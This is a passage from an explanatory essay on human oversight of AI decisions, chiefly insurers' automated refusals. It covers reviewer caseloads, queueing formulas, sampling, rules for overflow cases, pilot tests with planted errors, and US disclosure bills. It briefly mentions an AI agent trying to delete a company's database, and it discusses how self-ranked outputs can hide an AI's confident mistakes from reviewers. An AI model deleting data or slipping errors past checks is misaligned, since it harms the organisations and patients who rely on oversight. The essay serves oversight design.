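A more direct objection to the method is that hospitals record deaths, while an insurer has no list of wrongly refused patients. It would have to plant known errors and pay experts to decide a sample of cases again, which is more expensive and produces far less data. The method can still work, though, and an employer can assign caseloads to reviewers at random, which avoids the confounding that nursing researchers have argued about for decades.

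The most serious objection is that a reviewer may be less accurate than the AI. Few people expect extra nurses to harm patients, but extra review can make decisions worse. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, the model alone scored higher than doctors who had access to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

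Naito responds that a low error rate doesn't excuse token oversight where mistakes are severe, because the number of serious failures can still rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct, there will be fewer failures without them, whatever the volume.

This objection doesn't rule out the method either, but it changes what the employer has to measure. Nursing researchers could concentrate on missed problems, but a study of AI reviewers also has to count wrong overrides. If reviewers did more harm than good at every caseload, a cap would be the wrong remedy.

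### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. An insurer's software recommends 1,200 refusals a day, and 36 are wrong. Six reviewers have 400 minutes each, or 2,400 in total. If they spend two minutes on a case, they catch 30 percent of the errors they see, and if they spend six minutes, they catch 80 percent.

If the team checks all 1,200 refusals, it has two minutes for each and catches 30 percent of the 36 errors, or 10.8. At six minutes each, it can check only 400. A random 400 would contain 12 errors on average, and the reviewers would catch 9.6 of them. If the insurer can rank the refusals by risk so that the top third contains 70 percent of the errors, the cases they check would contain 25.2 errors, and they would catch 20.2. Checking all the refusals at six minutes each would catch 28.8 errors, but it would take 18 reviewers a total of 7,200 minutes.

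The ranking only has to be slightly better than random. Six reviewers do better with the top third than with a quick look at everything if that third contains more than 13.5 errors, or 37.5 percent of the total. A random third would contain 33.3 percent on average.

The results depend more on what the extra minutes achieve. The example assumes they are nearly as productive as the first two. Many tasks probably have diminishing returns, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build into their mathematical model of AI-assisted work. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the remaining errors every two minutes, they catch 66 percent in six minutes instead of 80. Reviewing the random third then catches 7.9 errors, well below the 10.8 from a quick look at everything, while reviewing the ranked third still catches 16.6.

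Wrong overrides also affect the result. Overriding usually takes longer than approving, so hurried reviewers may make fewer overrides, both correct and wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly override 1 percent of the correct refusals they check when they spend two minutes on each case, and 2 percent when they spend six.

| What the reviewers check | Reviewers | Errors caught, out of 36 | Wrong overrides |
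|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, two minutes each | 6 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| A random third, six minutes each | 6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| The riskiest third, six minutes each | 6 | 20.2 | 7.5 |
| Everything, six minutes each | 18 | 28.8 | 23.3 |

If a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad, having reviewers look quickly at everything is slightly worse than having no reviewers. Tripling the staff also does less good than checking the riskiest third, because the extra reviewers catch 8.6 more errors but make 15.8 more wrong overrides. The larger team does more good only if a missed error is at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrong override, which is probably the case for medical refusals.

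Reviewers have less room for wrong overrides as the software improves. If both mistakes are equally bad, review does more good than harm only when:

wrong-override rate < share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors caught ÷ share of outputs that are right

If 3 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, they can override up to 2.5 percent of correct outputs before they do more harm than good. If only 0.5 percent of outputs are wrong, that threshold falls to 0.4 percent.

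### The people whose cases nobody checks

Checking the riskiest third leaves 800 people a day with a refusal that no human has read, and about 11 of those refusals are wrong. UK law treats such refusals as solely automated. The ICO lets employers who use recruitment software either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or apply the extra legal safeguards for automated ones. An insurer that followed the same approach could check a third of its refusals, but it couldn't tell the other 800 people that a human had made the decision.

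The EDPS accepts that reviewing a sample can be practical when volumes are high, but warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for their group. It recommends representative samples, with more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) allows sampling for repetitive work, but its example is software that reads text from scanned pages, where the stakes are much lower than in a medical refusal.

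Ranking also makes reviewers dependent on whatever produces the ranking. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although it did not test the reviewers. If the software ranks its own outputs by confidence, its confident mistakes will all be among the 800.

The insurer can watch for this by replacing 20 of the 400 ranked cases each day with 20 random ones from the unchecked group. Over 20 working days, the 400 randomly chosen cases should contain about five errors. If reviewers found 15, the ranking would be missing far more errors than the insurer thought. Checking the random cases would take two hours of review a day, and it would let the insurer use the ranking without having to trust it. It would also address Naito's objection that when AI checks AI, someone must verify the checker.

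### What happens to cases above a cap

If the insurer caps each reviewer at about 67 cases a day, six reviewers can check 400 refusals. The cap makes careful review possible, but its effect on patients depends mostly on the rule for handling the other 800.

| Rule for the 800 cases above the cap | What happens each day | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| They wait for a reviewer | The queue grows by 800 | Everyone in the queue |
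| The insurer approves them automatically | It pays for about 789 treatments outside its rules | The insurer |
| The insurer refuses them automatically | About 11 patients wrongly go without treatment | Those patients |
| The software handles only 400 requests a day | The other 800 wait before the software sees them | Everyone in the queue |

If the cases wait, the queue reaches 4,000 after five days, and reviewing them all would take ten working days. That delay would be far too long under Medicare's 72-hour standard.

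Automatic refusal rewards an employer for hiring too few reviewers, because the employer saves on both wages and claims, whereas automatic approval makes it pay for the shortage. Approving the overflow therefore seems the better rule for insurance. It would be a bad rule for an AI agent that tries to delete a company's database, where waiting does the least damage. A sensible general principle is to choose whichever outcome people can most easily reverse.

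Slowing the software reduces the work if the software creates it, as a coding agent does, but only moves the queue if the work comes from outside, as patients' requests do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes that organisations using AI agents set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, at each level of risk, over a stated period. If the load went over the maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

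Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a general throughput cap. It improves on the ICO's "manageable caseload" by specifying what must happen when the load gets too high, but each organisation still has to work out its own numerical limit.

Naito wants to limit the work before it arrives. The proposal covers patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI has made them easy to write. The institution would fix its total review time, say 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work into the next week. People who submitted more than their allowance, or unusually long documents, would have to go through an identity check and a wait for each extra submission. Naito prefers this to a fee because rich applicants could easily afford one.

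Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem in this model. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff delays the problem by 2.6 years. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, Naito's scheme typically delayed it three years longer than better supervision alone.

This reasoning is persuasive for patent offices but not for health insurance. The number of patients with back problems does not grow by 30 percent a year when AI gets cheaper, and making patients wait as a deterrent would punish them for being ill. Naito similarly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload.

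### Why a fully booked team builds up long waits

Keeping every reviewer busy all day may look efficient, but it produces long queues even when there is just enough staff on average. Cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for noon, when five cases arrive together. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

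average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the share of working time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of case times divided by their average. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order. The table applies it to one reviewer who has 400 minutes a day and averages six minutes per case, with c equal to 1.

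| Share of time busy | Cases per day | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 53 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 60 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 63 | 1.9 hours |
| 99% | 66 | 9.9 hours |

Raising the caseload from 60 to 66 a day adds 10 percent to the work but makes the average wait 11 times as long. At 100 percent of capacity, the queue keeps growing. If six reviewers shared one queue, these waits would fall to roughly a sixth, but they would still rise sharply as the team approached full capacity.

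The 18 reviewers in the invented example are therefore too few. The work would fill all 7,200 of their available minutes, leaving no spare time for a busy morning. For reviewers to be busy only 90 percent of the time, the team would need 20 people.

Waits also grow when cases vary in difficulty. If 80 percent of cases take two minutes and the rest take 16, the average is 4.8 minutes. Cases would wait an average of 51 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 22 minutes if every case took exactly 4.8. A team with a mixed caseload therefore needs more slack than a team whose cases all take the same average time.

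Hurried review can also add to the queue. In the example, reviewers who look quickly at every case miss about 25 errors a day. If one in five of the affected patients appeals and each appeal takes a reviewer 40 minutes, the appeals take 200 minutes, or half of one reviewer's day. Bartolucci and Vivo call this kind of work "rework" and show that it can lengthen the queue even while the average case is handled faster.

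In the same model, a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs lets more outputs through unchecked as the queue grows and spends less time on the rest. Software can make a similar adjustment automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that sends people only the cases it is unsure about. When reviewers are at capacity, the system accepts a higher risk of mistakes so that fewer cases count as unsure.

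Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that the cheapest policy in their model is to send people fewer cases as the backlog grows. In the same model, when the software becomes less reliable, for example because it starts getting cases unlike those it was trained on, it should send people more cases, just as its mistakes are filling the queue. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. This is a good reason to keep some review time free on ordinary days.

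However, the policy's value depends on how it measures the cost of errors. Wang and Rachev define the cost of a wrong output as the organisation's expected liability, penalties and reputational damage. A patient who gives up after a wrong refusal may cost the insurer nothing, so a policy that minimised those costs would let that refusal through unreviewed whenever reviewers were busy. A fixed minimum of review for consequential outputs would prevent this, but it would mean longer waits or more staff.

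### Setting a cap by pilot

An organisation that can't use a caseload limit from another field can run an experiment to find its own. Naito suggests plotting each day's workload against its errors and keeping the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. But ordinary records don't separate the effect of workload from that of case difficulty, and the studies of nurses and patent examiners suggest there may be no such point. The organisation should decide in advance what miss rate it will accept, then deliberately vary the load to find the level at which reviewers exceed that rate.

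Suppose the insurer tests its six reviewers at 50, 100 and 200 cases a day. Each reviewer works at all three loads in a random order, and the insurer assigns cases at random so that hard cases don't cluster at one load. Before starting, it checks whether the reviewers can find planted errors with no time limit and no AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on people and AI systems that build and test software, recommends regular tests like this without AI. A reviewer who fails this test needs training more than a lighter caseload.

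The insurer then plants known errors at a fixed share of cases, say 5 percent. Planting the same number each day would make errors rarer at the higher loads, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 20 percent miss rate from a 30 percent one, the insurer needs about 290 planted errors at each load. Six reviewers would encounter that many in about 20 working days at 50 cases a day each, 10 days at 100 and 5 days at 200.

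The planted errors should resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest using past cases as well as invented ones, and having experts settle the right answers first, without time pressure. The gap between the experts' answers and what reviewers catch at their normal load shows how much the load impairs their review. The ICO lists a related option, a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. Experts should also recheck a random sample of ordinary cases to find kinds of mistakes that nobody planted.

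Experts can count wrong overrides by rechecking only the cases that reviewers overrode. Telling a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,300 correct outputs at each load. At 50 cases a day, the six reviewers would get through that many in eight or nine days. The experts would have to read perhaps a hundred overrides from that period, including the justified ones.

The pilot could affect people's real treatment. At 200 cases a day, reviewers might miss most of the wrong refusals, so someone else should check refusals before they take effect. That second check could make reviewers less careful, as it may have done in the Indianapolis cytology study.

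Pay can also affect the results. If reviewers earn bonuses for finishing cases, the pilot's results will reflect the bonus scheme as much as the workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career when an employer measures throughput.

Suppose the insurer will accept a miss rate of 30 percent. Reviewers miss 22 percent of the planted errors at 100 cases a day and 55 percent at 200. With 290 planted errors, the 22 percent figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the miss rate at 100 cases is acceptable even at the top of that range. The insurer should then compare wrong overrides at 50 and 100 cases, and test loads between 100 and 200 only if the extra output is worth the trouble. The six reviewers may also be unusually good or bad, so a large employer would need to test more people.

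The insurer would also have to lower the cap when cases get harder. If the pilot supported 100 cases averaging four minutes, a day of 12-minute cases would have a cap of 33. Naito proposes estimating difficulty from features a computer can count, such as a document's length and the number of sources it cites, then checking the estimate against recorded review times. Nobody has yet validated such a score. Records from an overloaded office would also make hard cases look quick, because reviewers were rushing them.

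The planted errors should continue after the pilot because they probably help reviewers catch real ones. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the catch rate along with the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per case and overrides. They would also reserve some decisions for people to make without AI, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to spot its mistakes. The insurer should repeat the pilot after any major change to the software.

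An employer that designs its own test can plant easy errors and use the results to justify a high caseload limit. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight, including whether reviewers have enough time. An outside auditor could choose the planted errors and keep the answers from the employer.

### Bills that would reveal the pace of review

Some American lawmakers want to make insurers disclose how long a review took, which is easier to legislate than a caseload cap. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11048*, a bill on AI in health insurance, would require every refusal notice to state how much time the clinician spent on the patient's records and whether they read the records or only a prepared summary. Insurers would also have to report review times to the state, and could be fined up to $5,000 for each violation, or $10,000 if it was wilful.

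Stating the review time on a notice doesn't prove that anyone read carefully, and it sets no minimum. But it would give a patient whose review took four seconds an obvious reason to appeal, and the state would get workload data to compare with appeal results.

The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 527* would require insurers to record who made each refusal and the date and time. The provision doesn't mention caseloads, but these records could reveal them. If one person's name appeared on 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, that person could have spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each.

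Other bills differ on when a person has to be involved. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, it is often unclear whether a human must make the original decision or only hear the appeal. If a law required a person only on appeal, a cap of 100 cases a day would protect only the few people who appealed.
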